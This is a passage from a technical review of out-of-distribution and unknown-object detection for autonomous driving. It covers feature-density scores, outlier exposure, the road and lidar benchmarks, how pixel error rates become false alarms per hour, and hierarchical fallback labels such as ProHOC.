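All three of P3Former's values are below 50%, so unknown points tended to be scored as more familiar than known ones. Energy was the best of the three on P3Former and by far the worst on LCPS-lidar. Another score, RbA, which is high when a point is rejected for every class, reached 89.8% on P3Former but only 50.7% on LCPS-lidar. A developer therefore can't choose a score from published results on someone else's network. Each score added no more than 0.25 milliseconds per scan, so trying several takes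 little extra computing time.

A detector with a respectable AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. Mask4Former3D with MSP has the second-highest AUROC in the table, but its FPR95 was 98.7%, so catching 95% of the unknown points would have meant also flagging 98.7% of the known ones.

### Distance and density in feature space

The layers before the classifier's output represent an image as a long list of numbers, called features. Similar images tend to have similar features, so an image whose features are far from those of all the training images is probably unfamiliar.

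Schmidt and colleagues use this idea to detect unfamiliar weather and surroundings. They pass every training image through the encoder of a segmentation network, average the features over all positions in the image, and store the resulting vector. For a new image with vector z, they find the 50th-nearest stored vector, z_(50), and compute

distance score = ‖z − z_(50)‖².

Using the 50th neighbour instead of the nearest keeps a few odd training images from making an unusual input look normal.

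Their alternative is a Gaussian mixture, which describes the stored vectors as a sum of bell-shaped clusters:

p(z) = Σ_j w_j N(z; μ_j, Σ_j).

Each cluster j has a weight w_j, a centre μ_j and a spread Σ_j. A low density p(z) means the image is far from every cluster. The mixture takes less memory because the vehicle stores only the clusters, not a vector for every training image.

Both methods worked well on most of the test sets. With Cityscapes as the familiar data, the mixture's FPR95 was 0.3% for a collection of fog, rain, snow and night images, 0.8% for Indian roads and 4.5% for artificial rain, but 64% for artificial fog. The fog result is probably the most informative, because the foggy images are Cityscapes images with fog added, so only the weather differs. The Indian images differ in camera and scenery, and the mixture may have responded to those differences.

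A score based on features still can't recover details that the encoder has discarded. Some researchers therefore use encoders trained on much larger and more varied image collections. Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, take features from DINOv3, a family of vision models trained without labels, and estimate a density at each position in the image. They use normalising flows, which are reversible functions that map the features of each class onto a Gaussian. Because the function is reversible, the exact density follows from the Gaussian and the amount of stretching along the way. The density of a feature vector z is then

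p(z) = Σ_y p(z | y) P(y),

where y runs over the known classes and P(y) is how often each occurs in training. A patch of fur that is improbable under every class gets a low density, even if softmax would have assigned it to "pedestrian" with confidence.

### One branch for the bear and another for the fog

Averaging features over the whole image works well for detecting fog, which changes almost every position, but poorly for detecting a bear. A bear that covers 1% of the positions moves the average by only 1% of the difference between the bear features and the features they replaced.

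Schmidt and colleagues therefore proposed a framework with two branches in 2025. For semantic cases such as the bear, a segmentation network estimates evidential uncertainty for each pixel and groups uncertain pixels into objects. For covariate cases such as fog, the framework computes the nearest-neighbour or mixture score for the whole image. The researchers also tried averaging the pixel uncertainties into one score for the image, which would have made the second branch unnecessary, but this failed, with an FPR95 of about 90% or more on every weather and location test.

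Both branches were tested together on Lost and Found, a benchmark of small obstacles on roads, with artificial fog added. Visibility is roughly 600 metres in the light fog and 150 metres in the dense fog. U3HS and Prior2Former are two segmentation networks that can serve as the semantic branch. The last column gives the FPR95 of the mixture score, which here is the share of clear images wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the foggy ones.

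| Fog | U3HS: AP | U3HS: FPR95 | Prior2Former: AP | Prior2Former: FPR95 | Fog detection: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 26.1 | 66.6 | 16.8 | – |
| Light | 51.7 | 45.4 | 67.6 | 16.0 | 92.3 |
| Medium | 49.6 | 43.8 | 68.2 | 15.3 | 84.6 |
| Dense | 50.1 | 40.8 | 69.6 | 17.6 | 47.8 |

Schmidt and colleagues argue that failing to detect light fog matters little because light fog barely affects the network. Their Cityscapes results fit this argument, since denser fog was both more harmful and easier to detect. From light to dense fog, the overlap between Prior2Former's output and the correct labels fell from 76% to 68%, while the FPR95 of fog detection, where lower is better, fell from 84% to 7%.

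On Lost and Found, the false-positive rate of U3HS rose from 26% to 45% in the lightest fog, where the fog branch is close to useless. A vehicle with this network would get many more false alarms about obstacles and no usable warning that fog was the reason. Prior2Former hardly changed, so the problem depends on the network. Its AP rose slightly with the fog, possibly because artificial fog fades distant clutter that the network would otherwise flag. Real fog might affect both networks differently from artificial fog.

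### Pixels, boxes and lidar points

Anomaly segmentation assigns an OOD score to every pixel, so an unknown object always receives some score and is harder to miss entirely. But scores computed pixel by pixel tend to be high in scattered specks and along the edges of ordinary objects. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) grades methods by whole objects, using a measure from 0 to 100 that combines missed objects and false alarms. On small road obstacles, MSP and simple distance methods scored below 12, while Mask2Anomaly, a network that predicts whole regions, scored 69.8.

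Delić and colleagues reduce the specks with SAM3, a model that outlines objects when given a point or a word. They average the OOD score within each outline, then set the score to the minimum wherever SAM3 recognises road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky. This removes a false alarm caused by a drawing on the road, but would also remove a real alarm if SAM3 misclassified a flat obstacle as road.

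In object detection, most methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs can only score the boxes that the detector proposes. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that if a detector has learned to treat objects outside its known classes as background, there is no box to score. They tested VOS, which trains the detector with artificial outliers in feature space but does not teach it to propose boxes around them. VOS found 16 of 557 unknown road obstacles.

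Lidar measures the position of each point, but an unknown object may return very few points. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) adds that real scans are sparse, incomplete and irregularly spaced, which makes familiar and unfamiliar shapes harder to tell apart. Cameras capture more detail, so combining the two sensors seems an obvious remedy.

*ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) retrieves relevant features from eight camera images for each occupied patch of ground in the lidar scan. The retrieved features can change a lidar point's own features by at most a tenth of their length, so that the existing OOD score still applies. Removing this limit raised FPR95 from 10.6% to 77.8%.

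ReinSeg reduced FPR95 to 10.6%, from 34.9% for LIDO, the lidar method it builds on. Most of the improvement came from adapting the lidar network to the new data, which alone reduced FPR95 to 12.9%. Adding cameras reduced it by the remaining 2.3 percentage points and raised AP from 30.0 to 35.7. Yan and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding cameras to Mask4Former3D. The model recognised known classes much better on familiar routes, but its AUROC for unknown objects fell with all five scores they tried.

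### Training with stand-in outliers

None of these scores requires an example of an unknown object. Outlier exposure takes the opposite approach and shows the network stand-ins during training. In its classic form, the network learns the usual classes from ordinary images, and a second term in the loss rewards it for spreading its probabilities evenly on the outliers:

L = L_familiar + λ L_outlier, where L_outlier = −(1/K) Σ ln p_k.

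For the bear with logits 4, 1 and 1, the outlier term is 2.09. Its minimum is 1.10, reached when all three logits are equal. The developer chooses λ, the weight of this term.

Ilyas and colleagues adapt the idea to object detectors by adding an "unknown" class. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and got 90 kinds, mostly household items and animals. An image generator then painted these objects into street photographs, either on empty road or in place of something already there. When prompted to replace a car with a penguin, the generator sometimes painted another car, and training on that picture would have taught the detector to label cars as unknown. A second model, which finds objects named in a text prompt, found 1,307 such cars and tightened the boxes around the unusual objects.

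The finished training set had 10,702 images with 15,604 artificial unknowns. On a benchmark of road obstacles, the detector found 85.2% of unknown objects, up from 25.5% when the same detector was trained without outliers. On more varied scenes, recall fell slightly, from 60.9% to 57.3%, but false detections fell from 6,772 to 1,222.

The training made the detector somewhat worse at detecting known objects, especially rare ones. AP fell by 1.2 points for cars but by 3.5 for bicycles, 3.2 for trailers and 2.4 for motorcycles. These rarer classes had few examples to begin with, and the generator painted over some of them. A developer who used the method to catch unknown objects would have to check that it didn't make the detector worse at detecting rare known objects, such as wheelchairs.

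The main objection to outlier exposure is that the network learns the chosen outliers rather than what lies outside the training data in general. Delić and colleagues write that the quality and coverage of the outliers limit how well such methods can perform. More specifically, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, object that researchers usually paste in objects from other image collections, which a network can detect by their unfamiliar texture. The network may then ignore a traffic cone in the middle of a lane because its texture is familiar.

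Ilyas and colleagues tested the objection that the detectors had mainly memorised the test objects. Of their 90 kinds of outlier, 20 also appear in the test sets, so they retrained the detectors without those 20. For comparison, they retrained them without 20 kinds that appear in none of the test sets. With one detector, AP on Lost and Found fell from 32.0 to 30.5 without the overlapping kinds and to 31.5 without the comparison kinds. With another, it fell from 29.2 to 25.6 and 25.1 respectively. If the objection were right, removing the overlapping kinds should have lowered AP much more than removing the comparison kinds. It lowered AP slightly more for the first detector and slightly less for the second, which suggests that variety in the training outliers matters more than an exact match with the test objects.

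This answers the simplest form of the objection well, but 70 other kinds remained in training, and many may resemble the ones removed. The result doesn't show how the detectors handle an object unlike anything on the list. Some evidence also suggests that the detectors learned how the outliers were arranged. They did worse on images with dense groups of unknown objects, such as a flock of sheep, and no training image had more than three outliers.

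Mu and colleagues addressed their own criticism by moving objects that already belong in a street, such as bins, onto the road, so that the texture is familiar and only the location is wrong. They made more than 6,000 such images and trained on them together with conventional outliers. This adds misplaced familiar objects to the range of outliers, but the developer still decides what counts as misplaced.

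Some methods do well without training on outliers. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an AP of 75.0 on the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found, higher than every outlier-exposure method in its comparison. The comparison omits some methods, such as *OoDDINO* (2025), which reports 93.1 on the same benchmark.

### The main road benchmarks

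Lost and Found (2016) contains footage, filmed from a car, of small obstacles such as boxes placed on the road. It was recorded with the same camera setup and in the same country as Cityscapes, so the obstacles are almost the only things in the images that are unfamiliar to a network trained on Cityscapes.

The two main parts of Fishyscapes (2019) are a selection of Lost and Found images with more detailed labels and Static, a set of Cityscapes images with foreign objects pasted in. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes Fishyscapes as a pioneering test of uncertainty estimates in city driving.

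SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) has two tasks. AnomalyTrack has larger objects anywhere in the scene, in images collected from the web, and ObstacleTrack has small obstacles on the road surface. The organisers keep the correct labels secret, so nobody can tune a method on them directly. A later benchmark, OoDIS, adds labels for individual objects to SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes. Its AP is calculated on boxes or outlines and is not comparable with pixel AP. Ilyas and colleagues' best detectors scored 57.6 on its road obstacles, 29.4 on its anomalies and 39.2 on Fishyscapes. The best earlier method in their comparison scored 48.5, 22.7 and 22.7. Delić and colleagues also claim the best results on OoDIS.

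Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) believe their lidar dataset, *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, is the first public road-anomaly dataset with detailed 3D labels. It has 72 driving sequences, some with objects the researchers came across in traffic and others with objects they placed themselves, including buckets, chairs and surfboards. DriveOSS (Yan and colleagues, 2026) has 12,661 scans, including some recorded at night, in rain and in snow. Its annotators marked an object as unknown if it was on or right beside the drivable surface and did not belong to any of 19 known classes.

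The table shows the method with the highest pixel or point AP found for each benchmark. For DriveOSS it also shows LIDO, which has a lower AP but a much lower FPR95.

| Benchmark | Method | AP | FPR95 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, no fog | Prior2Former | 66.6 | 16.8 | Schmidt and colleagues |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | PixOOD | 93.6 | 0.5 | Mu and colleagues |
| Fishyscapes Static | LARAD | 98.0 | 0.04 | Mu and colleagues |
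| AnomalyTrack | LARAD | 96.6 | 2.5 | Mu and colleagues |
| ObstacleTrack | MultiShiftSeg | 95.3 | 0.07 | Mu and colleagues |
| STU (validation) | ReinSeg | 35.7 | 10.6 | Zhang and colleagues |
| DriveOSS (test) | Mask4Former3D with RbA | 12.6 | 100 | Yan and colleagues |
| DriveOSS (test) | LIDO | 4.4 | 32.7 | Yan and colleagues |

Delić and colleagues claim the best result so far on ObstacleTrack. The result in the STU row may not be the best either, because Zhang and colleagues don't compare their method with *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which uses the same benchmark.

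The near-perfect camera results do not carry over well from one benchmark to another. PixOOD leads on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, but on AnomalyTrack its AP is 68.9 and its FPR95 is 54%. LARAD leads on AnomalyTrack, but its AP drops to 77.8 on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, where it is less sensitive to very small obstacles because it relies on scene layout. A developer who chose the leader on either benchmark would get a mediocre detector for the other kind of hazard.

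Small differences between papers also deserve little weight, because papers can list different scores for the same method. For SML, an older method, Mu and colleagues list an AP of 36.6 on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, while *OoDDINO* lists 22.7.

Lidar scores are much lower, partly because unknown points are rare. In the STU validation scans, about one point in 2,200 belongs to an unknown object, so a random ranking would have an AP of only 0.05. ReinSeg scores 35.7, which is far better but still leaves many false alarms.

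### From error rates to false alarms

Suppose one camera frame in 100,000 contains an unknown hazard, and a detector catches 95% of such frames while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary ones. In 100,000 frames there is one hazard, which the detector will probably catch, and there are about 5,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

(0.95 × 0.00001) / (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.00019,

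or about one in 5,300. At ten frames per second, a false alarm would occur every two seconds on average. To get as many real alarms as false ones, the developer would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 105,000 frames, roughly 5,000 times lower.

Even this understates the problem, because a hazard usually stays in view for more than one frame. If each hazard is visible for five seconds, it appears in 50 frames, and the vehicle meets one only every 139 hours. The detector would wrongly flag about 250,000 frames between one hazard and the next.

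Most of the benchmarks' FPR95 values can't be put directly into this calculation, because they count pixels or lidar points and a vehicle reacts to objects. In images of two million pixels, an FPR95 as low as 0.07% still means an average of 1,400 false pixels per frame. If they form one patch of about 37 by 37 pixels in every frame, the vehicle gets a false alarm in every frame. If they all fall in a few bad frames, or are scattered so thinly that a minimum-size rule removes them, it may get almost none.

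In Zhang and colleagues' lidar results, ReinSeg wrongly flags 20.55 million ordinary points in 1,960 scans at the threshold that catches 95% of unknown points. That is about 10,500 per scan, compared with 42 correctly flagged points. The published rate would be the same whether those 10,500 points formed one large stretch of road or a thousand specks of ten points each. About 97% of the wrongly flagged points lie on the road surface, so ignoring alarms off the road would hardly help.

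The 95% has the same weakness because it counts pixels rather than objects. A nearby sofa might cover 50,000 pixels and a distant tyre 500. A detector that finds the whole sofa but misses the tyre detects 99% of the unknown pixels but only half the objects. In *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), an ensemble has a point-level AUROC of 90.9% on STU but recovers only 17.7% of the unknown objects.

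FPR95 is also somewhat optimistic because researchers set the threshold using the test data's labels, which aren't available on the road. Yan and colleagues instead set each threshold on one group of DriveOSS recordings and applied it to another. LIDO did best, but of all the points that it flagged as unknown or that truly were unknown, only about 1% belonged to both groups.

To convert any of these figures into alarms per hour, a developer needs a rule for grouping pixels or points into objects, a minimum object size, and many hours of ordinary driving to count alarms in. Benchmarks full of unusual objects contain little ordinary driving.

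Filtering over time is the natural way to reduce false alarms. Suppose the vehicle raises an alarm only after three flagged frames in a row, and the errors in successive frames are independent. The chance of three false flags in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, which leaves about 4.5 false alarms per hour instead of 1,800. A hazard in view for 50 frames would almost certainly still trigger an alarm. Waiting for three frames delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres. But with one hazard every 139 hours, the system would still raise about 625 false alarms for each real one.

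The independence assumption is also too optimistic. Sensor noise and brief reflections change from frame to frame, and filtering removes many of them. But a manhole cover with an unusual pattern looks unusual in every frame, so it passes the filter however many frames the developer requires. Missed hazards persist in the same way. If the network confidently mistakes the bear for a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. A different viewing angle may correct some of these errors as the car approaches, but the car then has less distance in which to brake.

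The practical benefit of filtering over time is still an open question for these methods. Schmidt and colleagues leave processing over time to future work, and Yan and colleagues list reliance on single frames as one limitation of their benchmark.

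## Falling back on a broader category

An alarm signals that an object is unfamiliar but doesn't describe it, so the planner can't distinguish a deer from a concrete block. Several researchers propose that a system unable to name an object should fall back on a broader category, such as "animal". The categories form a class hierarchy, a tree whose leaves are specific classes such as "bicycle". Each node above the leaves is a superclass, which covers several classes.

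*ProHOC* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2025) gives the example of a perception system trained on bicycles, electric scooters and mopeds. Many parts of a driving system treat all three as slow-moving vehicles. If a unicycle or a penny-farthing appears, the label "slow-moving vehicle" is correct and lets the planner roughly predict its behaviour. "Bicycle" would be wrong, and "unknown" would give the planner little to act on.

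Zhang, Lu and Betz (2025), in *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection*, compare a deer with a construction barrier. If a car labels the deer "unknown animal", it can wait because an animal may move, whereas it can drive round a barrier labelled "unknown obstacle" because the barrier will stay where it is.

### Pooling the examples

A superclass can pool the training examples of all its members. In the counting model described earlier, where u = K / (K + N) for K classes and N examples, 14 examples of deer among ten classes give an uncertainty of about 0.42. If the developers replace the ten classes with four superclasses, and the recordings contain 3,000 animals of all kinds, u falls to 4/3,004, or about 0.001. Most of this drop comes from the extra examples, since 14 examples among four classes would still give an uncertainty of about 0.22.

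Pooling also reduces class imbalance. In nuScenes, cars outnumber wheelchairs by about 980 to 1, but they outnumber wheelchairs and strollers together by only 313 to 1. About a third as much evidence from a blurry patch is then enough to outweigh the higher frequency of cars.

However, N counts only examples that look like the object ahead. The 3,000 animals are evidence about a deer only if it shares visible features with them, such as four legs and a horizontal body. If only 60 of the 3,000 resemble an unfamiliar ostrich, u is 4/64, or about 0.06. If none do, u is 1 and pooling hasn't reduced the uncertainty. The new object doesn't have to resemble every member of the pool, because a network can learn a superclass as a collection of different appearances. A donkey, for example, only has to resemble the horses in the pool.

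Wallin and colleagues tested whether training on broad labels helps. They trained one network on specific classes and added up its probabilities within each superclass, then trained other networks directly on the superclass labels. On images of classes that none of the networks had seen, the networks trained on broad labels chose the right superclass more often:

| Images | Trained on specific labels | Trained on broad labels |
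|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and animals | 68.5% | 70.1% |
| Biological species | 73.6% | 76.5% |
| Aircraft | 50.3% | 67.3% |

Their explanation is that a network trained to separate cat breeds may rely on fur patterns, which an unknown breed may not share, whereas one trained only to separate cats from dogs may rely on the shape of the ears and tail. The gain was large for aircraft but small for the other two collections. Although the researchers told the system how broad each answer should be in this test, it still chose the wrong superclass for about a quarter to a third of the unknown images.

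### Deciding where to stop

On the road, the system itself has to choose how specific a label to give. *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced this task. A classifier that has learned two breeds of cat and two of dog should label a dachshund "novel dog" and a pika, a small relative of the rabbit, "novel animal".

One of their methods works down the tree from the root. Each superclass has its own classifier, which chooses among the superclass's children, and the search continues as long as the classifiers are confident. Confidence here means distance from an even split over the n children:

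D = Σ (1/n) ln[(1/n) / p_k].

With two children, probabilities of 95% and 5% give D = 0.83, while 60% and 40% give only 0.02. If the threshold is 0.2, the search continues in the first case and stops in the second. To make the classifiers uncertain about unfamiliar images, Lee and colleagues train each one to assign equal probabilities to its children when the image comes from another branch, such as when the cat classifier is given a dog.

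When the search works downwards, a mistake near the root sends it into the wrong branch, and no later step can correct it. Their other method therefore adds an artificial "novel" child under every superclass and chooses among all the leaves and novel children at once. No training images of novel classes exist, so the researchers create substitutes by temporarily removing parts of the tree. Removing "Persian cat" turns pictures of Persian cats into examples of "novel cat", and removing the whole "cat" branch turns them into examples of "novel animal".

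Combining the two methods worked best. When adjusted to classify 50% of known images correctly, the combined system placed 53.6% of novel images at the right node on a dataset of animals, 43.3% on one of birds and 18.8% on ImageNet, which is much larger and has about 16,000 novel classes. Lee and colleagues chose 50% to compare methods fairly. A driving system would need to recognise far more than half of all familiar objects, and raising that share lowers the accuracy on novel ones.

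*Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* (Linderman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also puts a classifier at each node, but multiplies the probabilities along the path to each leaf before making a decision. If a classifier near the root is uncertain, the system can still reach the right leaf when the later classifiers are confident. It follows the path from the root towards the most probable leaf and stops where the confidence falls below a threshold.

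On a 100-class version of ImageNet, this method placed 73% of unknown images correctly while classifying 74% of known ones correctly. But 15 of the 17 classes held out as unknowns came from large branches near the root, so they differed greatly from the training classes. When Wallin and colleagues ran the method on three other datasets, with unknowns from various depths of the hierarchy, it placed only 8% to 14% of the unknowns correctly, even though they had tuned its thresholds on the test data. Most of its wrong answers were too specific, a tendency Linderman and colleagues had also observed.

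### How ProHOC chooses a label

ProHOC (probabilistic hierarchical OOD classification) needs no thresholds. It trains a separate network for each depth of the tree, using the same images but broader labels at the upper levels. It also adds an "unknown" child under each superclass and calculates that child's probability from the networks' outputs.

Suppose a unicycle appears and the depth-one network gives "slow-moving vehicle" a probability of 0.9, while the depth-two network gives 0.35 to "bicycle", 0.30 to "scooter", 0.15 to "moped" and 0.20 to classes in other branches.

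The score for "unknown slow-moving vehicle" adds two signs that the object doesn't belong to a known child class. One is the probability outside the branch, which is 0.20. The other is the entropy of the probabilities within the branch, after ProHOC rescales them to add up to one. Here they become 0.44, 0.375 and 0.19, and their entropy (with natural logarithms) is 1.04. The score is therefore

s = 1.04 + 0.20 = 1.24.

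The three known classes have a combined probability of 0.80. ProHOC divides the score and each class's probability by the total, 1.24 + 0.80 = 2.04, so that they add up to one. It then multiplies each result by the 0.9 from the depth-one network.

| Answer | If it is a slow-moving vehicle | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown slow-moving vehicle | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Bicycle | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Scooter | 0.15 | 0.13 |
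| Moped | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Something in another branch | – | 0.10 |

For a clear view of a bicycle, the depth-two network might give 0.97 to "bicycle" and 0.01 each to "scooter", "moped" and the other branches. "Unknown" would then get only 0.11 within the branch.

As a side effect of the formula, the probability of "unknown" depends partly on how many children the superclass has, because the maximum entropy grows with the number of classes. When the network gives every child the same probability, "unknown" gets 0.41 if there are two children and 0.75 if there are twenty.

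ProHOC does not simply pick the most probable answer. It picks the one with the smallest expected distance from the truth, where distance is the number of steps between two nodes in the tree. "Bicycle" is one step from "slow-moving vehicle" and two from "scooter". If the remaining 0.10 belongs to leaves two steps below the root, such as types of car, the expected distances for the unicycle are

- slow-moving vehicle: 0.35 × 1 + 0.10 × 3 = 0.65
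- bicycle: 0.55 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.10 × 4 = 1.35

and ProHOC chooses "slow-moving vehicle".

In this example the most probable label also has the lowest expected distance, but that isn't always the case. Suppose the probabilities are 0.40 for "bicycle", 0.30 for "scooter", 0.10 for "moped" and 0.20 for "unknown slow-moving vehicle". "Bicycle" is the most probable, but its expected distance is 1.0, compared with 0.8 for "slow-moving vehicle". When all the probability lies within one such branch, the broad label has the lowest expected distance unless a single leaf has more than 50% of the probability. ProHOC will therefore also fall back on the broad label for familiar objects that are hard to see clearly, which seems sensible for a car.

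The calculation so far assumes that the object belongs somewhere below the root of the tree. A vehicle will also meet objects that don't, such as a mattress when the tree covers only road users. For these, Wallin and colleagues add an "unknown" option at the root and use the entropy of the deepest network as its score. On aircraft, this option caught 78% to 94% of images from three unrelated collections, and average accuracy on known and unknown aircraft fell only from 50.3% to 47.1%.

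However, the same option would change the answer for the unicycle. The entropy of the depth-two outputs is at least 1.34, so plain "unknown" gets a score of at least 1.34/2.34, or 0.57, and "unknown slow-moving vehicle" drops from 0.55 to 0.23. The system would lose the useful label because it was uncertain about the kind of slow-moving vehicle. The aircraft results suggest that this doesn't happen often with aircraft, but a developer would have to check the score at the root on road images.

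### What the broader answers cost

Wallin and colleagues compared ProHOC with an ordinary classifier that always predicts a specific class, so it never places an unknown image correctly. Accuracy here is balanced, meaning every class counts equally regardless of how many images it has.

| Dataset | Known classes: ordinary classifier | Known classes: ProHOC | Unknowns at the right node: ProHOC |
|---|---|---|---|
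| SimpleHierImageNet (everyday objects and animals) | 79.7% | 62.5% | 30.3% |
| iNaturalist19 (species) | 72.4% | 57.7% | 35.6% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 84.7% | 78.0% | 22.7% |

On SimpleHierImageNet, ProHOC places 30% of unknowns correctly, but its accuracy on known classes drops by 17 percentage points. Familiar objects far outnumber unfamiliar ones on a normal road. If one object in 1,000 is unknown, then for every 1,000 objects, a system with these rates would lose about 172 correct specific labels and gain 0.3 correct broad labels.

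That comparison is too harsh, because many of the lost labels are replaced by true but broader ones. "Slow-moving vehicle" counts as an error for a bicycle, although it may lead to the same driving decision. Tree distance gives partial credit for such answers. For known classes in the aircraft and species datasets, ProHOC's average distance from the truth was smaller than the ordinary classifier's (0.41 against 0.49, and 0.78 against 0.85), even though its accuracy was lower. On SimpleHierImageNet it was larger, at 0.96 against 0.82. For unknown images, the average distance fell on all three datasets, for example from 2.12 to 1.45 on SimpleHierImageNet.

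A developer who can't accept the loss can leave the entropy out of the score. On SimpleHierImageNet, this raised accuracy to 67.8% on known classes but lowered it to 19.2% on unknowns.

None of the three datasets contains road scenes. Wallin and colleagues also had ProHOC classify whole images, so it didn't have to find small objects in traffic. The method uses one network per level of the tree. The SimpleHierImageNet tree is 11 levels deep, which would be a heavy load for a vehicle's computer, but a driving tree would probably need only two or three levels.

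### Traffic signs

Traffic signs come closest to a fair test of this approach on road images. *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Ruiz and Serrat, 2022) gives the example of a system that has learned the signs for speed limits of 10, 20, 50, 90 and 120. When shown a sign for 30, it should answer "unknown speed limit sign".

The network learns a typical feature vector, called a prototype, for every class and superclass. Training places the prototypes of related signs close together, and the system gives a new sign the label of the nearest prototype. It compares the sign with all prototypes at once, so it can't choose a wrong branch near the root of the class hierarchy, as a top-down search can. An adjustable bonus for superclasses controls how readily it assigns a superclass instead of a specific class.

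Ruiz and Serrat treated the rarest sign classes as unknown, discarding those with fewer than ten images. This makes the test unusually relevant to rare road events. The table shows how many novel signs the system assigned to the right parent class.

| Dataset | With 80% of known signs correct | With 90% of known signs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua-Tencent 100K | 81% | 75% |
| Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset | 36% | 24% |

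The difference between the datasets fits the condition about shared features. Tsinghua-Tencent contains only standard circular and triangular signs, and designers deliberately make signs with related meanings look similar. Mapillary has signs from around the world, including direction and information boards. Ruiz and Serrat also merged signs that share a meaning but look different into one class, so a superclass there covers a wider range of appearances. Mapillary has other difficulties, such as images from many different cameras, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

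Even a correct parent class may omit information the car needs. "Unknown speed limit sign" indicates that a limit applies but not which one. In the Mapillary tree, "no left turn" and "no right turn" share the parent "no turn", and a car that took this label literally at a junction might avoid a legal turn. A broad label suits the unicycle better because the car should respond in much the same way to its siblings in the tree.

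### Finding the object first

Wallin and colleagues, like Ruiz and Serrat, start from an image of the object. But a vehicle has to find the object first, and as explained earlier, detectors learn to treat everything unlabeled as background.

Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, argue that detecting any unknown object is not a well-defined task, because nobody can list in advance what counts as an object. It is unclear, for example, whether a car's tyre is one. They suggest looking only for unknown members of a known superclass, such as animals. Developers can then decide what the detector should find and measure how well it finds it.

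The best AP for unknown objects was 41.8 for animals, 18.7 for vehicles and 9.9 for traffic signs. For animals and vehicles, the best method was an ordinary detector with a simple rule that called an object unknown when its two highest class scores were close together. The detectors had trained on 24 kinds of animal but only six kinds of vehicle, which may explain part of the gap between those two results. If so, the variety in a pool matters as well as its size, but animals may also look more alike than vehicles do. Variety can't be the whole explanation, because the detectors did worst on signs despite having trained on 230 kinds. Hosoya and colleagues consider none of the methods good enough for practical use.

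*Unknown-Aware Hierarchical Object Detection in the Context of Automated Driving* (Zhou, Wandelburg and Beyerer, 2023) builds the tree into a detector for driving. One module locates objects and another classifies them within the tree, and neither needs examples of unknown classes.

Zhang, Lu and Betz take a similar approach in BOUND, which another version of their paper calls TARO. When a proposed box matches no labelled object, BOUND trains the network to rule out the known specific classes, but not superclasses such as animal or vehicle. The network therefore doesn't learn to treat deer as background when a deer in the training images is unlabelled. If the network gives such a box a high score for a superclass, BOUND treats the box as a possible unknown object during training.

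BOUND also links each class's score to that of its parent:

adjusted score = child's score × (parent's score)^α.

The network learns α separately for each class. If the child scores 0.8 and the parent 0.5, the adjusted score is 0.40 when α is 1 and 0.70 when α is 0.2. A high α suits a sparrow because it looks like a typical bird. A penguin needs a lower α because it may score poorly as a bird.

The researchers tested BOUND on everyday photographs rather than driving scenes. The table shows the share of unknown objects it found and the share of those it gave the right parent class. The last column multiplies the two. The first two rows use different splits of the same 80 classes into known and unknown. Their ranges cover three training stages, each with more known classes than the last.

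| Test | Unknowns found | Right parent, among those found | Found and placed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related classes spread across stages | 21–22% | 15–30% | 3–6% |
| Related classes grouped in one stage | 23–28% | 4–5% | about 1% |
| LVIS (about 1,200 classes), tree of depth 3 | 26.8% | 79.5% | 21% |
| LVIS, tree of depth 5 | 26.3% | 38.1% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result in the second row to missing superclasses. A detector trained on animals but on no kind of food can't have learned what "food" looks like, so its choice of parent for an unknown cake is arbitrary. For driving, this means every superclass needs well-known members. A developer can't expect an "unknown animal" category to work without animals in the training data.

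The two LVIS rows show the trade-off between specificity and correctness most directly. The deeper tree allows more precise answers, but the share of correct answers falls by half. The larger problem in every row is that BOUND misses more than 70% of the unknown objects, and it can't give a broader label to an object it hasn't detected. Zhang and colleagues write that such detectors learn what an object is from the known classes, so they tend to miss objects that look very different from those classes.

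### Trees for looks and trees for driving

Most of the trees in these experiments come from WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning, so they may group classes that look different. Ruiz and Serrat point out that "carnivore" covers both bears and cats, which share no clear visual feature that distinguishes them from other animals. Wallin and colleagues rearranged their ImageNet tree to reflect appearance, partly because it had placed laptops nine steps away from computer keyboards. They acknowledge that their method can't be expected to work if related classes don't look alike.

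A category tree based on appearance may be wrong for driving, however. A pushchair and a shopping trolley are both wheeled frames with a handle, but hitting the pushchair could kill a child. A category such as "wheeled frame" would hide this difference from the planner. *VOLA* (2026) objects to visual categories more generally, because planning works with costs and constraints, such as whether the car can enter an area and how severe a collision would be. It proposes predicting properties like these directly instead.

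Developers could instead build the tree around behaviour. "Slow-moving vehicle" is already such a category, since it groups objects by how other parts of the driving system treat them. Zhang and colleagues note that developers can adapt their WordNet tree to the application. For example, a developer could put pushchairs and wheelchairs under "vulnerable person" and shopping trolleys under "light movable object".

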